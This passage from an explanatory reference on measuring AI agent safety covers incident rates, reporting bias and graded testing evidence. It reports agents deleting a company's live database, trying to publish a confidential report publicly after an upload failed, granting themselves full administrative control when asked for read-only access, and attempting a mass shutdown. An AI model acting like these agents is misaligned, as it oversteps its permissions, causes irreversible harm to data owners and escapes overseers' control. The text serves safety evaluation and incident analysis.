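The loss was much smaller than it first seemed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that within days Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting data. The delay would give the owner two days to notice a mistaken deletion, which would lower L in the formula for expected loss. It wouldn't change p, because an agent would be just as likely to delete the wrong database.

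In August, Anthropic described three near misses in which the automated check stopped agents used by its own staff. One was the attempted mass shutdown described earlier. In another, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the third, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

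The near misses did no damage, but the damage they could have done differed. An administrator can withdraw excessive access before anyone uses it, but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential report to a stranger. A firm can therefore use near misses to identify which actions need a barrier before anything goes wrong.

At PocketOS and in the attempted leak, the agent ran into an ordinary obstacle and found a dangerous way round it. Testers could create such obstacles deliberately, for example by giving an agent an expired password and leaving one with broader access within reach. A few hundred of these tests could reveal more about severe failures than thousands of jobs in which everything works.

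### Why incident counts need a denominator

The number of incidents can rise while agents become safer. If agents cause 10 serious incidents in a million jobs one year and 30 in six million jobs the next, the count triples but the rate halves, from 10 per million jobs to five. Crash counts for driverless cars have the same problem. Companies reported 927 crashes to the federal regulator in one recent 12-month period, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others don't publish their driverless mileage.

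The denominator should include only the jobs in which the harm was possible. If agents wrongly delete one live database in a million sessions, but could reach a live database in only 10,000 of those sessions, the rate for a firm that gives its agent that access is one in 10,000. Using all actions as the denominator would make most agents look very safe, because few actions are irreversible.

Incomplete reports distort the count as well. The AI Incident Database collects news stories, including several about the PocketOS deletion, but few journalists will write about a small firm that restored a backup. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions its near misses came from, so they could be three events in a thousand sessions or in ten million, and the company presumably chose the most instructive ones. Both kinds of report help list what can go wrong, but a firm can't use either to calculate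 p.

A firm can get a usable rate of incidents and near misses from its own records by defining both in advance and dividing their total by the number of jobs that could have produced one.

### Evidence for low, medium and high stakes

The following grades are this reference's synthesis, not an established standard. The numbers come from the rule of three, on the assumption that the jobs are varied and carefully checked. If reviewers catch only 40% of failures, a firm should multiply the numbers by 2.5. The billing migration belongs in the middle grade if the firm can restore the old system and refund wrong charges, and in the top grade if it can't.

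- Low stakes, where failures are cheap and easy to undo, such as drafts and internal scripts: about 30 of the firm's own jobs, fully checked, without a serious failure. This rules out failure rates above 10%. Someone should also have tried undoing the agent's work at least once, and people should keep checking a sample.

- Medium stakes, where failures are expensive but the firm can recover, such as changes to billing code or customer records: about 300 clean jobs, or 300 randomly chosen results from one large job that someone has checked independently. The firm should have measured its reviewers' detection rate, practised restoring the old system, and kept the backups for longer than its slowest errors take to surface. After a change of model, it should repeat the tests on saved jobs before relying on the old record.

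- High stakes, where a failure could injure someone, ruin the firm or cause a large loss that nobody can reverse: at least 3,000 clean jobs with the same version of the agent, which rules out failure rates above 0.1%, and more if the expected loss requires it. The firm should also have tested the agent with deliberate obstacles and hidden instructions, and compared its error rate with that of people doing the same work. Barriers outside the agent's control should limit the worst case, and outside experts should review the whole safety argument. If the acceptable failure rate is too low to test and no barrier can limit the damage, the agent can prepare the irreversible step, but a person who has checked the work independently should carry it out.
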